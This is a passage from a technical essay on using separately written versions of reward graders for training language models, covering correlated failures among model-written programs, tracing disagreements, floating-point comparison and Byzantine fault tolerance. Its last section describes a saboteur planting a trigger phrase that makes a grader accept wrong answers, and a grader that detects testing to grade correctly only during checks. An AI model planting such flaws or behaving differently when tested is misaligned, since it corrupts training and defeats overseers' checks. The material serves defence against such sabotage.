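| All in one language | 0.37 | 0.37 |
| In at least two languages | 0.44 | 0.44 |
| All from one prompt | 0.41 | 0.42 |
| From at least two prompts | 0.44 | 0.44 |

Each "all from one" row fixes one factor and lets the others vary, so the drop below 0.44 is roughly the loss from sharing that factor. Sharing a model causes the largest drop, sharing a language causes a smaller one, and sharing a prompt causes almost none. Going from three versions to five barely changes any of the figures.

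Average reliability rose from 0.88 for one solution to 0.90 for three and 0.91 for five. The 0.88 is hard to reconcile with the same paper's finding that only about 68% of the solutions that survived the filter passed every test, though the two figures may average over the problems differently. Either way, the comparison between rows is more trustworthy than the absolute values.

Nogueira and colleagues count the tests that two solutions both fail, then score the pair by how many standard deviations that count is above the average expected by chance. Suppose each solution fails two of ten tests. By chance, they would share 0.4 failures on average, with a standard deviation of 0.53. If they fail the same two, the score is $(2 - 0.4)/0.53 = 3$. The average score over all pairs was 2.04 on ordinary tests and 3.39 on edge cases, such as the largest permitted input.

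Much of the rise in the score on edge cases comes from the larger number of tests. When two solutions fail exactly the same tests, the score reaches its maximum of $\sqrt{T-1}$, where $T$ is the number of tests. That maximum is 3 for the ten ordinary tests and about 4.4 for the 20.6 edge cases that a problem has on average. The observed scores are about two-thirds and three-quarters of these maximums, respectively, so edge cases do make the overlap worse, and a grader's difficult inputs are mostly edge cases.

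Some pairs of models did much better than others. OpenAI's open-weight model GPT-OSS and Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash had the lowest overlap score, 0.80, and votes that combined them reached an effectiveness of 0.59 with three versions and 0.69 with five. Two small models, Ministral 3 and the 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5-Coder, did worse in a vote of five than their single solutions did on average. No combination beat the best single model, GPT-OSS, which reached a reliability of 0.98 alone, compared with 0.97 for the strongest pair, GPT-4.1-mini with GPT-OSS.

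The researchers also read about 650 partly correct solutions to 15 of the problems. On one problem, which asks whether values on a grid are connected, 34 solutions failed in 16 different patterns. But most of the 34 made the same mistake of relying on overall quantities, such as the size of the grid, and ignoring how the values were arranged. Two graders can disagree often enough to look independent while sharing a misconception, and repairing each disagreement would leave the misconception in place.

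### Pairing a person with a model

Neither of these studies includes human programmers. Almeida, Gashi and colleagues (2026), in *Effectiveness of LLM-based Software Diversity for Reliability Improvement*, compared programs by 14 models with thousands that people had submitted to an online contest site before language models were in common use. The study used three simple number problems. It counts a pair as failing only when both programs fail, which assumes that a team resolves every disagreement correctly.

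Pairs with one human program and one model program usually did best. One problem was to determine whether one number divides the factorial of another. When single programs for it failed on an average of one test in 100,000, a human pair was 212 times as reliable as one program, a model pair 119 times and a mixed pair 407 times. In some cases, mixed pairs failed together less often than they would have if their failures were independent.

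These factors are too large to take literally. To reach such low failure rates, Almeida and colleagues removed the worse programs from each collection until most of the remaining programs had no faults. If only one remaining program in a thousand has a fault, a random pair is a thousand times as reliable as one program, even when all the faulty programs fail on the same inputs. The ranking of the pairs is informative, but a team with two particular graders should not expect the pair to be several hundred times as reliable as one grader.

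The best explanation for the ranking is that people and models make different mistakes. One of the problems takes two whole numbers and asks for the longest of certain sequences that start between them. Human programs failed about 43% of the time on 3,725 of the 5,000 test cases. The first number is larger than the second in exactly 3,725 cases, so many people probably assumed that the numbers arrive in ascending order. Commercial models failed on only about 2.5% of these cases, although smaller open-weight models often failed on them too. On another problem, the models failed almost all the test cases and the people did not, apparently because the models got the output format wrong.

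The commercial models may have avoided the ordering trap because they had been exposed to online discussion of the problem, a possibility Almeida and colleagues acknowledge. Models implementing a new grader specification won't have that advantage.

Shafique, Miller and Heymann (2026), in *A Study of the Reliability of Agentic AI-Generated Programs*, found a similar difference in larger programs. They had Claude Code write ten standard Linux utilities from the documentation alone, then tested these and the existing human-written versions with random input. Claude Code's versions were typically at least as reliable, with fewer memory errors, but they were more likely to hang. Random input exposes crashes and hangs, not wrong answers, so the result is more relevant to a grader's timeouts than to its verdicts.

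Using two human teams is now less different from having one model write both versions than it was in 1986, because both teams may use the same coding assistant. If they do, the comparisons in which one model wrote every version may describe them better than the old experiments do. A team that pays for a human version should therefore ask the programmer to work without an assistant, or at least without the model that is writing the other version.

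### Where the studies disagree

Ron and colleagues recommend voting among agents, while Nogueira and colleagues advise a team to test the best single model before using a panel. Both found far more joint failures than independent failures would produce, and both found that voting improves on the average version. Their recommendations differ because Ron and colleagues compare the vote only with an average version, while Nogueira and colleagues also compare it with the best one. No vote could beat the best versions in the launch interceptor study either, since 27 versions never failed. Voting is most useful when a team cannot tell which of its versions is best, but a few thousand reliably labelled answers are usually enough to find out.

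Studies disagree more about the effect of programming language. Changing the language made little difference in the launch interceptor study and a moderate difference in the contest problems. In Almeida and colleagues' study, a model's C++ program paired with a model's Java program was up to 44,378 times as reliable as one program, compared with 4,790 times for pairs from the whole collection of model programs. Part of the gap comes from removing weak programs, which inflates all such factors. The kind of fault probably matters too. A misconception about circles survives translation from Python to Rust, whereas a number that overflows in C++ may be harmless in Python.

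The evidence also conflicts on whether stronger models make better partners. Nogueira and colleagues found that the failures of stronger models overlapped less with those of other models, but *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that the more accurate two models were, the more often they agreed when both were wrong. That study relied largely on multiple-choice questions, which offer only a few wrong answers, and strong models probably fall for the same misleading ones. Most programs can fail in many more ways, but a pass/fail grader cannot, so it may behave more like a multiple-choice question.

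All three experiments with generated programs are narrow. Ron and colleagues used one specification and one program from each combination, so their results can't separate an agent's ability from luck. The specification may also have been in the models' training data, because it has been public since the 1980s. Nogueira and colleagues tested mostly small or older models on self-contained contest problems with a single correct behaviour. They argue that this favours diversity, because real specifications are more ambiguous. But ambiguity can also lead builders to make different choices, which a comparator can detect, so the direction of the bias isn't obvious.

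### Builders for a reward grader

The most useful way to make versions of a grader differ is to have different models write them. A model's supplier is a poor guide to whether it is different enough. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* reports that two models from different companies, with no publicly known connection, gave the same answer to 99.87% of the questions both got wrong. Tieman and Markou (2026), in *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models*, suggest measuring the difference from the models' writing. Their method compresses answers from two models together, and the more patterns the answers share, the smaller the result. Across 38 models, the most different fifth of pairs by this measure agreed on wrong answers about half as often as the most similar fifth, after correction for chance, but still more often than chance would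 produce.

A team can have each candidate model write a grader from the same specification, then run all the graders on answers whose correct verdicts are known. It can keep the most accurate grader and the one whose errors overlap with it least. The second grader also needs to be accurate, because a bad grader often disagrees with the others and creates work for the people who investigate. The selected pair also needs a check on fresh answers, since the best of many pairs on one sample got there partly by luck.

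A different programming language is worth requesting if it also changes the libraries, since two maths graders written in Python will probably use the same symbolic algebra package. Contest programs mostly contain all their own logic, so the contest studies may understate the benefit of changing languages.

Using different prompts is hardly worth the effort, judging by the 0.03 difference in overlap that Nogueira and colleagues found. Raising the model's temperature, which makes its choices more random, is a little more useful. Almeida and colleagues found that pairs of model programs failed together less often at high temperatures on two of their three problems. But the number of usable programs also fell, in one case from 3,723 to 1,964, and temperature made no difference when a model program was paired with one written by a person.

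Two studies of models show why the builders need separate workspaces. In *On the risk of coding before testing* (2026), models that wrote tests after seeing faulty code detected only 14% of the faults, significantly fewer than when they wrote the tests independently. *Scientific Coding with Large Language Models* (2026) examined 249 attempts in which an agent's program had failed an independent check. In 71 of them, the program and the agent's own reference calculation shared an error or an unchecked assumption. In one case, the model Kimi K3 misread a material parameter and calculated the expected test results from the same misreading, so its tests passed.

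When the task is to find gaps, starting without the builder's conversation can matter more than using a different model. Sion and April (2026), in *Who Verifies the Builder?*, planted 46 faults in three small software services and compared the builder's own tests with tests by a verifier that started without that conversation. The verifier found more of the faults, and using a model from another provider did not raise the number further. The builder's programs were correct and its tests were merely incomplete, so there was no misconception for another model to correct. A different model can help more where builders tend to share a misconception, as with the circle.

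Weak evidence on reviewing supports the same conclusion. Song (2026), in *When Does a Second Model Help?*, planted 150 errors in 30 pieces of code and writing. One review by the model that had produced the pieces, in a fresh session, plus one by a different model found 56.7% of the errors, compared with 42.7% for two reviews by the original model. But two reviews by the strongest of the other models did about as well as the mixed pair, so the gain may come from that model's ability rather than from using different models. The study also has only one author, and some of its data are transcribed records without the models' raw output.

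The answers used to test the graders should not all come from language models, no matter who writes the graders. *Rethinking Verification for LLM Code Generation* (2025) found that test suites built mainly from models' programs often missed the faults in human-written programs. This matters less in training, where the graded answers come from a model. But the policy keeps changing, and a human tester may think of answers that the policy has not yet learned to write.

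If the budget allows only one human contribution, a list of awkward answers with their verdicts is probably more useful than a complete second grader, because the list can check both the specification and every version that a model writes later. A human-written second grader is the better choice when the specification is new and the models' versions all agree, since they may agree only because they share a misreading.

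## Comparing the versions and settling disagreements

Once two builders have delivered their graders, the team runs both on the same answers and investigates any differences. Susan Brilliant and Knight describe several safety-critical projects that used this kind of back-to-back testing. L. Gmeiner and U. Voges compared two versions of a reactor protection system after all their other checks and still found 18 errors, about 14% of all the errors they detected. The developers of the Airbus A310's slat and flap controls skipped module tests because they considered each version the most stringent possible test of the other. Sperry, which built an automatic landing system, worried about faults common to both versions and made the comparison only one part of its validation. Sperry's approach suits graders better, because comparing two graders cannot reveal the errors they share.

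### Choosing the answers

Most of the answers should come from the policy, because the team wants to know how often the graders will disagree in training. Brilliant and Knight cite Duran and Ntafos, who concluded that inputs drawn as they occur in service are right for estimating reliability, while inputs drawn evenly from all possible inputs may be better for finding errors. A team can use both, as long as it counts them separately. A 2% disagreement rate is a useful estimate of disagreement in training if every answer came from the policy, but of little use if half came from a list of awkward cases.

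The awkward cases should sit on the boundaries of the specification. A testing method by White and Cohen, also described in Brilliant and Knight's review, uses points on each boundary and points just off it. If a grader must accept decimals within 0.01 of the reference and the reference is 0.3, the boundary answers are 0.29 and 0.31, and 0.2899 and 0.3101 lie just outside. Every decision in the specification has a boundary like this, including the time limit and the rule for choosing between two boxed answers.

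A script can generate the rest of the test answers at random. It takes answers with known verdicts and rewrites them as Xin did, by adding spaces, changing the notation or altering a digit. Since the right verdict on each variant is certain, these answers can also expose a mistake that both graders make.

The team can check whether the collection of answers is varied enough by using mutation testing, an idea from DeMillo, Lipton and Sayward. These researchers made copies of a program with small defects and required the tests to tell each copy from the original. For a grader, the defects might be a tolerance ten times too large or a missing step that should remove commas from numbers. If the collection doesn't distinguish a defective copy from the original grader, it needs more answers that would expose that defect.

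### Tracing a disagreement

For each answer, the comparator should record every version's verdict, intermediate results and running time, and log crashes and timeouts separately from rejections. With more than two versions, the team also counts the disagreements between each pair.

Tracing starts at the first step where the recorded values differ. The three disagreements below are invented and assume a specification that accepts decimals within 0.01 of the reference.

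| Answer | Reference | Version 1 | Version 2 | First difference | Cause |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| "7." | 7 | Reject | Accept | Version 1 extracted "7." and version 2 extracted "7" | Bug in version 1 |
| "2/4" | 1/2 | Accept | Reject | Version 1 compared values and version 2 compared characters | Gap in the specification |
| "0.31" | 0.3 | Reject | Accept | Both compared numbers and got different results | Tolerance |

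A bug needs a fix in one version. If the specification has a gap, someone has to decide what it should require and send the new wording to both builders. A tolerance problem may not need a change to either program.

When the versions first differ at the same step and in the same way, the disagreements probably have the same cause, so a person can read a few from each group instead of all of them. Grouping also protects against a plausible but wrong diagnosis. Hugging Face's evaluation guide reported that a standard harness accepted only about 94% of its own reference answers and attributed the failures to difficulties in parsing LaTeX. Xin sorted the failures of one LaTeX-reading grader by cause and found that 93.0% came from whitespace and punctuation, which are much easier to fix than a parser.

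A language model can help sort the disagreements, but it should not make the final decision. Gupta and Joshi report that one model-based grader had 33.6% false positives and 16.2% false negatives on 500 maths problems. People make mistakes too. Brilliant and Knight point out that a hand calculation is in effect another version, so checking by hand is a "tedious form of comparison testing".

### Settling it without copying the majority

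Settling disagreements by majority vote can give the wrong result, although the usual description of N-version programming assumes that the majority is correct. For example, only Math-Verify's LaTeX configuration accepted Xin's unreduced fractions. If the specification treats "2/4" as correct when the reference is "1/2", that configuration was right every time.

The person who settles a disagreement should therefore work from the specification, without knowing how many versions accepted the answer. If the specification doesn't settle the question, it has a gap, and choosing the more popular verdict would hide that gap.

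Repairs can also make the versions more alike. Suppose one grader accepts 10,001 for 10,000 and the other rejects it. If someone decides that the second is too strict and loosens its tolerance to match, the disagreement disappears, and both graders accept wrong answers to every question whose answer is a large whole number. Even when a repair is correct, a builder who copies the other version's method also copies any other faults in it. It is better to tell the builder only the disputed answer, the correct verdict and the relevant sentence of the specification. The builder then finds the fault and looks for other inputs that it affects.

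After each repair, the team reruns the whole collection and compares the new version's verdicts with the old one's. *Using Back-to-Back Testing for a Regression Test and Porting* (Vouk, 1990) examines this kind of check, in which testers compare a program with its own earlier release or with a copy on another machine. If a repair to the removal of full stops also changes verdicts on fractions, the builder has introduced a fault. The team should also run this check after a library upgrade.

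The versions as first delivered are worth keeping, along with a log of every disagreement and its cause. The repaired versions will agree on the answers that guided the repairs, so testing whether the repairs also work on other cases requires new answers.

### When two correct versions disagree

Both programs in the table above implement the tolerance in an ordinary way, but they disagree about "0.31". Version 1 subtracts the reference from the answer and checks that the difference is at most 0.01. Version 2 adds 0.01 to the reference and checks that the answer is no larger. These tests are equivalent in exact arithmetic, but computers usually store decimals as binary numbers of limited length, which means rounding most of them. In standard double-precision arithmetic, 0.31 − 0.3 gives 0.010000000000000009, which is more than 0.01, so version 1 rejects the answer. 0.3 + 0.01 gives exactly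 the stored value of 0.31, so version 2 accepts it.

Brilliant, Knight and Leveson (1989) named this difficulty in *The Consistent Comparison Problem in N-Version Software*. It affects any program that compares a calculated number with a threshold. Two versions may calculate the number in different orders, get results that differ in the last digit, and end up on opposite sides of the threshold, though neither programmer has made what a reviewer would call a bug. The angle that Ron and colleagues' agents measured in two directions is an example.

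Rounding before comparing moves the threshold for disagreement but doesn't remove it. If both versions round the difference to ten decimal places, they both accept "0.31". However, their limit is now about 0.01000000005 instead of 0.01, and two calculations that land on either side of the new limit will still disagree. Rounding can't prevent this in a control program that handles continuous measurements, because some measurement can always fall near the new limit.

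A maths grader has better options, because its inputs are short pieces of text. Nearly all answers to a question like this have only a few digits, so ordinary answers will not fall on the limit if it is moved to 0.01000000005. Exact arithmetic is even better when the answer and the reference are both fractions or finite decimals. A program that stores 0.31 as 31/100 gets a difference of exactly 1/100, and the specification then only has to state whether a difference equal to the limit is acceptable. For a reference such as $\sqrt{2}$, which has no exact decimal form, the specification can require more digits than any answer is likely to have.

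The comparator has the same problem if it compares intermediate numbers. Suppose it treats values within 0.05 of each other as equal, and three versions report 1.00, 1.04 and 1.08. The second matches both of the others, but they don't match each other, so whether there is a majority depends on how the comparator groups them. Pullum, in *A new adjudicator for fault tolerant software applications*, calls the lack of a way to handle several correct results one of the practical limits on N-version programming, and lists the consistent comparison problem among the causes.

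Disagreements of this sort cluster at a threshold. If the log contains forty disagreements and the difference equals the tolerance in every one, the team should change the specification and let both builders follow it, rather than changing either program directly.

### Graders that were meant to do the same job

Separately written scoring programs have caused confusion before. In 2023, Hugging Face investigated why its public leaderboard gave Meta's LLaMA models lower scores than Meta had published on MMLU, a benchmark of multiple-choice questions in 57 subjects. It compared three implementations: the original code by the benchmark's creators, Stanford's HELM and EleutherAI's Evaluation Harness. The largest LLaMA model scored about 64% with the original code and HELM, but about 49% with the Harness.

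The three programs used slightly different prompts and defined a correct answer differently. The original code compared the probabilities that the model gave to the letters A, B, C and D and took the highest. HELM required the right letter to be the model's most probable next word of all possible words. The Evaluation Harness, at the time, compared the probabilities of the complete answers, including their text. All three methods were reasonable, and the benchmark's specification had never settled which was right.

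Xin's audit does something similar for graders of maths answers, in much more detail. Of its 4,990 reference answers, 2,990 came from three existing datasets. Xin generated the other 2,000 because sets and intervals made up only 0.1% of the dataset answers. Xin then used 43 rewriting rules, in 14 categories, to turn each answer into variants. Some rules, such as adding a line break, cannot change an answer's meaning, and Xin calls the original and its rewrite a certified-equivalent pair. Other rules, such as adding 1 to the answer, certainly make it wrong.

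A third group of rules covers cases, such as adding a unit, in which the right verdict depends on what the grader is for. Xin reported these separately. Xin also scored each grader only on the categories it claims to handle, using a list that Xin drew up and published so that others could challenge it. The four graders gave a total of 307,420 results.

| Grader | Method | Accepted | Gave a verdict | Largest source of failures |
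|---|---|---|---|---|
| String grader from the DeepSeek-Math project | Cleans up both answers and compares characters | 95.2% | 100% | Whitespace and punctuation (50.3%) |
| Cascade | Compares characters, then numbers, then uses the SymPy algebra package | 87.3% | 87.3% | Unreduced fractions (52.0%) |
| Math-Verify, LaTeX | Parses LaTeX and compares mathematically | 79.9% | 100% | Whitespace and punctuation (93.0%) |
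| Math-Verify, plain | Parses plain expressions and compares mathematically | 53.8% | 100% | Whitespace and punctuation (74.1%) |

The cascade judged every rewrite correctly except those on which it crashed. It is also the grader that accepts 10,001 for 10,000, so its accuracy here applies only to correct answers.

Without the 2,000 generated answers, the acceptance rates were 87.8%, 88.3%, 84.1% and 57.5%, in the order of the table. Xin concludes that the ordering is preserved, but the top two, the string grader and the cascade, change places. The gap between best and worst shrinks from 41 points to 31, so the graders still differ a great deal.

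### What the disagreement table leaves out

Xin also measured how often each pair of graders disagreed about the certified-equivalent rewrites, counting only rewrites on which both gave a verdict. Since all the rewrites are correct, the published counts also allow an estimate of how many both graders in a pair wrongly rejected, if a crash counts as a rejection. For example, the plain Math-Verify configuration rejected about 18,220 of the 31,266 rewrites and the LaTeX configuration about 6,290. They disagreed on about 15,600, so both rejected about 4,450.

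| Pair | Disagreement rate | Rewrites that neither accepted | Expected if failures were independent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Math-Verify plain and LaTeX | 49.9% | 4,450 | 3,660 |
| Math-Verify plain and string grader | 48.0% | 3,650 | 2,380 |
| Math-Verify plain and cascade | 53.4% | 3,650 | 2,310 |
| Math-Verify LaTeX and string grader | 31.4% | 270 | 820 |
| Math-Verify LaTeX and cascade | 22.0% | 280 | 800 |
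| String grader and cascade | 0.4% | 3,960 | 520 |

The pair in the last row has by far the lowest disagreement rate, but its failures overlap the most. The cascade crashed on 3,967 rewrites, and the string grader rejected at least 3,950 of those. Both graders therefore denied a reward to almost 4,000 correct answers, more than seven times as many as independent failures would produce, while the table shows them agreeing 99.6% of the time. The cascade starts with a character comparison, so it probably accepted the answers this step could settle and crashed on nearly everything else. A team that recorded crashes as rejections would see even closer agreement. If it recorded them as a separate outcome, it would see nearly 4,000 answers that one grader rejected and the other crashed on, and it would surely investigate.

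The LaTeX configuration of Math-Verify pairs much better with the string grader. The two disagree on nearly a third of the rewrites, and both miss only about 270, a third of the number expected if their errors were independent. Most of the LaTeX configuration's errors come from stray full stops and line breaks, which the string grader usually strips out. The string grader's errors come mostly from notation, such as unreduced fractions, which the LaTeX configuration handles. Nearly all the rewrites that both miss are sets, which the string grader isn't meant to handle.

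Even the two Math-Verify configurations, which share a library, disagreed more often than they failed together, partly because they have different purposes. For example, the plain configuration rejected 93.8% of the rewrites in one category of fractions, but it is not meant to read them.

These figures can't predict how two graders built from one specification would behave, because the four builders had no common specification. Their disagreements may reflect different aims, and a second builder told to accept "2/4" would have done so. The two configurations of one library are not separately built versions. A direct trial would have several builders each write a grader from the same specification, run every version on labelled answers from a policy in training, and count the answers that more than one version graded wrongly, much as Knight and Leveson did with the launch interceptor programs.

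### What agreement proves

The arithmetic for failure-free tests also works for disagreements. If two graders agree on all of 10,000 answers drawn at random from the policy's output, the team can be 95% confident that the graders disagree on at most about 3 in 10,000 such answers. For any large number of answers $n$, the bound is about $3/n$.

The calculation assumes that the answers are independent, and answers from a training run usually are not. The policy writes several answers to each question, and a grader that mishandles one is likely to mishandle the others. Gupta and Joshi cite a measured intraclass correlation of 0.53 for groups of eight, where 0 means that failures within a group are unrelated and 1 means that the whole group fails or succeeds together. If disagreements cluster in the same way, the usual correction divides the sample size by $1 + 7 \times 0.53 = 4.7$. The 10,000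 answers then count as about 2,100 independent ones, and the bound rises to about 14 in 10,000. Using one answer per question avoids the need for this correction.

Either bound also limits the difference between the graders' error rates, because an error that only one grader makes always produces a disagreement. The graders are therefore almost equally accurate, but the 10,000 agreements would look the same whether both were wrong about one answer in 10,000 or one in five.

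Putting an upper limit on how often both graders are wrong together requires correct verdicts from another source. If a person checks 300 randomly chosen answers that both graders accepted and finds no mistakes, the same rule gives at most about 1% false positives among the agreed acceptances. The agreed rejections need their own sample. In one audit of 226,000 rejected answers that Gupta and Joshi cite, 38.5% were correct, mostly rejected because of differences in language, formatting or notation. It also makes sense to sample more heavily from hard questions, because an overall average can look acceptable even when the error rate on those questions is high. A model-based grader that works without reference answers rejected 49.0% of correct answers in the hardest quarter of problems and 0.6% in the easiest.

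### How much slower comparison is than checking

Comparison is still a cheap way to find faults, even when the versions share some of their failures. Brilliant and Knight worked out how cheap. Take a fault in one grader that causes errors on a fraction $p$ of answers. With the correct verdict for every answer, the team would expect to find it after $1/p$ answers. Now suppose the other grader is also wrong on a share $r$ of the answers that trigger the fault. They call $r$ the overlap ratio. Only the remaining share produces a disagreement, so the expected wait is

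$$\frac{1}{(1-r)\,p}$$

That is the worst case. It applies if the other grader's fault never causes an error on its own. If it does, someone may find that fault first, and after its repair every error from the first fault becomes visible. When both faults cause errors alone equally often, the expected wait is

$$\frac{2-r}{2(1-r)\,p}$$

| Overlap ratio | Wait compared with checking every answer, equal case | Worst case |
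|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.5 times | 2 times |
| 0.9 | 5.5 times | 10 times |
| 0.98 | 25.5 times | 50 times |
| 1 | Never found | Never found |

These are averages, and the actual wait varies widely. To have a 95% chance of finding a fault, the team needs about three times the average number of answers. For a fault that affects one answer in 1,000, that means checking 3,000 answers by hand. With an overlap ratio of 0.9, the worst case requires running 30,000 answers through both graders, but people need to look only at the disagreements. Brilliant and Knight conclude that comparison is almost as good as knowing every correct verdict, except for faults whose overlap ratio is very close to one.

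The model assumes that the team investigates every disagreement, repairs each fault at once and introduces no new ones. Using it also requires a value for $r$, which nobody knows in advance. Xin's counts suggest how much $r$ can vary with the choice of partner. The plain configuration also rejected about 71% of the rewrites that Math-Verify's LaTeX configuration rejected, while the string grader rejected only about 4% of them.

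## Catching a builder who plants a flaw

Comparing two graders exposes a fault quickly if the second grader rarely makes the same error. A planted flaw should therefore be easy to find, because an honest builder has no reason to write it. Suppose a dishonest builder makes a maths grader accept any answer, right or wrong, that contains the phrase "as a careful reader will see". No misreading of the specification leads to that rule, so a second builder will not write it by accident, and the graders will disagree on the first wrong answer that contains the phrase.

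Unlike a careless builder, a saboteur chooses where the flaw acts. The flaw can be triggered only by inputs so rare that no comparison sample contains one, or it can sit in something that every version uses. A saboteur can also imitate a mistake that honest builders make. Of the 48 launch interceptor programs by coding agents that passed the acceptance test, 18 computed the wrong circle around three points. If a saboteur had planted that mistake, a version picked at random from the 48 would have had a 37.5% chance of sharing it, in which case comparing the two would have missed it. Even a comparison that found the mistake would not have shown whether it was deliberate.

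Littlewood and Strigini (2004), in *Redundancy and Diversity in Security*, argue that the benefit of using different versions of a system against a deliberate attack depends on how strongly the versions' failures depend on each other, as it does with accidental faults. Security engineers often doubt that redundancy helps against such attacks, because someone who can defeat one copy of a system can defeat an identical copy in the same way. Littlewood and Strigini also defend the use of probabilities, even though an attacker acts on purpose, because the system's owner does not know what the attacker will do or when. A team with two graders can likewise estimate the chance that its sample contains a trigger of a given rarity without knowing what the trigger is.

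### The Byzantine generals

A result in distributed computing helps determine how many versions are needed for a given number of dishonest builders. *The Byzantine Generals Problem* (Lamport, Shostak and Pease, 1982) describes generals camped around a city who communicate only by messenger and must agree on a plan. Some are traitors, who may send any message to anyone. Engineers now call a fault Byzantine when the faulty component may behave arbitrarily, including by lying and colluding with other faulty components.

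The problem reduces to one commander sending an order to several lieutenants. All loyal lieutenants must obey the same order, and if the commander is loyal, they must obey the order he sent.

Three generals cannot guarantee this if one of them may be a traitor. Suppose the commander is loyal and orders an attack, but Lieutenant 2 is a traitor and tells Lieutenant 1 that the order was to retreat. Lieutenant 1 must attack, because a loyal commander told him to. Suppose instead that the commander is the traitor, and orders Lieutenant 1 to attack and Lieutenant 2 to retreat. Lieutenant 2 truthfully reports an order to retreat. Lieutenant 1 has received the same messages as before, so he must attack again. By the same reasoning, Lieutenant 2 must obey the order he received, whatever Lieutenant 1 tells him, so he retreats while Lieutenant 1, who is also loyal, attacks.

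Four generals can solve the problem. Each lieutenant tells the others what order he received, then follows the majority of the three orders, including his own. If the commander is loyal and one lieutenant lies, each loyal lieutenant has two true reports and one false one. If the commander is the traitor, all three lieutenants are loyal and relay their orders truthfully, so they end up with the same three reports and make the same decision.

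In general, coping with $f$ traitors requires at least $3f + 1$ generals. If some method let six generals cope with two traitors, three generals could use it by each playing the parts of two of the six. A single traitor among the three would control only two of the six parts, so the method would still work. But three generals cannot cope with one traitor, so no such method exists. The same argument rules out $3f$ generals for any $f$.

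Lamport and colleagues also show that this limit disappears if the generals sign their messages and nobody can forge a signature. If a commander signs contradictory orders, the lieutenants can identify him as a traitor as soon as they compare them.

### How many graders that takes

Much of the traitor's power comes from telling different people different things. A grader cannot give different people different verdicts if a single comparator runs every version, records one verdict from each and gives everyone the same record. The comparator must work correctly, and builders must be unable to alter it. Each version must also be deterministic, always giving the same verdict on the same answer.

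Suppose one builder is dishonest ($f = 1$) and a wrong answer triggers the planted flaw. With two versions, the honest one rejects the answer and the poisoned one accepts it. The comparator reports the disagreement, and a person can then check the answer against the specification to find out which version is wrong. With three versions, two reject the answer and one accepts it, so a majority vote gives the right verdict without any investigation. In general, if $f$ builders are dishonest, $f + 1$ versions include at least one honest version that can expose the others, and $2f + 1$ versions include an honest majority.

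Without a trusted comparator, the Byzantine generals problem can return. Suppose that three organisations, one of them dishonest, train copies of one model on separate machines. Each runs its own grader, sends the verdict to the other two and rewards its copy according to the majority. If the two honest graders agree, they outvote the dishonest organisation. But if one accepts an answer and the other rejects it, the dishonest organisation can send "accept" to the first and "reject" to the second. Each honest machine then sees a majority for its own verdict, and the copies of the model receive different rewards. Adding a fourth organisation and having the machines relay the verdicts they receive prevents this, because all the honest machines then have the same list of verdicts. Signing the verdicts also prevents it, because the honest machines can then discover the contradiction and discard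 both messages.

| What the team wants | Versions needed | One dishonest builder | Two dishonest builders |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expose the flaw, with a trusted comparator | $f + 1$ | 2 | 3 |
| Outvote the flaw, with a trusted comparator | $2f + 1$ | 3 | 5 |
| Outvote the flaw and agree on the result, without a trusted comparator but with signed verdicts | $2f + 1$ | 3 | 5 |
| The same, without signatures | $3f + 1$ | 4 | 7 |

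Most training teams run their own graders on their own machines, so the first two rows apply to them. Their main worry should be whether the comparator and the versions meet the conditions.

A saboteur can deliberately make a grader nondeterministic. If the grader can read the clock, use the network or detect whether it is running in a test, it can grade correctly during the comparison and incorrectly afterwards. The team can run every version in the same sealed environment for both comparison and training, with no access to the clock, the network or signs of a test. It can also regrade some of the training answers later and check that each version gives the same grades as before.

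The comparator itself can contain a flaw. Avizienis, in *Software fault tolerance* (1990), considers writing several versions of the supervising program too, but suggests that verifying a single version may be more practical because the program has limited complexity. This is even more plausible for graders, because a comparator that runs a few programs and compares their verdicts is short enough for several people to read in full.

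Honest mistakes count towards $f$ as well as sabotage. Suppose that one builder in ten gets a certain kind of answer wrong. A vote of three honest versions then fails on such an answer with probability 2.8%. If a saboteur wrote one of the three and made it always wrong on these answers, the vote fails whenever either honest version is wrong, which has probability $1 - 0.9^2 = 19\%$. Comparing the three verdicts is more reliable, because they all agree on the wrong one only if both honest versions are wrong, which has probability 1%. A vote needs five versions to give the right verdict despite one saboteur and one honest mistake on the same answer.

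### When every copy has the same fault

Formulas such as $3f + 1$ assume that at most $f$ participants are faulty, and a single common cause can push the number past that limit. Miguel Castro and Barbara Liskov faced this problem with BFT, a program library that runs a service on several computers, called replicas, and keeps it working even if some of them are faulty or controlled by an attacker. The client accepts a result once at least $f + 1$ replicas have returned it, since at least one of them must be non-faulty.

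BFT needs $3f + 1$ replicas partly because it works over networks like the Internet, where a silent replica can't be told apart from a slow one. With $n$ replicas, the system must be able to proceed with replies from only $n - f$ of them. Any two groups of that size share at least $n - 2f$ members, and the overlap must include an honest replica, so $n - 2f > f$, which means $n > 3f$. Graders don't need this many copies. Their comparator can set a time limit and record a missing reply as an outcome, and the graders don't have to agree on the order of requests, because the verdict on one answer does not depend on earlier answers.

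BFT required all replicas to run the same program, so a bug that a certain request always triggered would make them all fail at once.

In *BASE* (2003), Castro, Rodrigues and Liskov extended the library so that each replica could run a different existing program. They define a common specification of the service's behaviour. A small program called a conformance wrapper goes around each implementation and translates its behaviour to match the specification. Two more functions convert each program's stored data into a common format and back, so that healthy replicas can repair a damaged one. In one test system, a file service, each replica could run a different off-the-shelf file system. They call the approach "opportunistic N-version programming" because it uses versions that competing vendors have already written.

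A grader team could do the same with public graders. The string-based grader from the DeepSeek-Math project would need a wrapper that extracts the boxed answer, and Math-Verify would need one that strips full stops. The people who wrote the public graders are probably strangers to each other, which makes collusion less likely than among colleagues. But the graders were not written for one specification, so the wrappers would have to reconcile many differences. Castro and colleagues also used the same wrapper around all the implementations in their file service. This saved effort, but a flaw in the wrapper reaches every replica, so whoever writes a shared wrapper needs as much scrutiny as the comparator.

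BASE also restarts each replica at intervals from a clean state, even if nobody suspects a fault. The bound on faulty replicas then applies to each interval rather than to the system's whole life. A team could similarly reload each version of a grader regularly from a protected copy of the code it compared, which would undo any tampering since delivery.

The Ethereum blockchain relies on separately written programs on a larger scale. Several teams write client software from a public specification, and each operator chooses a client. Validators, the participants who approve blocks, deposit currency as a stake, and a block becomes final when validators holding two-thirds of the total stake have voted for it. A faulty client used by less than a third of the stake therefore cannot finalise a wrong block or stop the others from finalising correct ones. This is the $3f + 1$ rule applied to stake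 instead of the number of generals, and the protection fails if most operators choose the same client.

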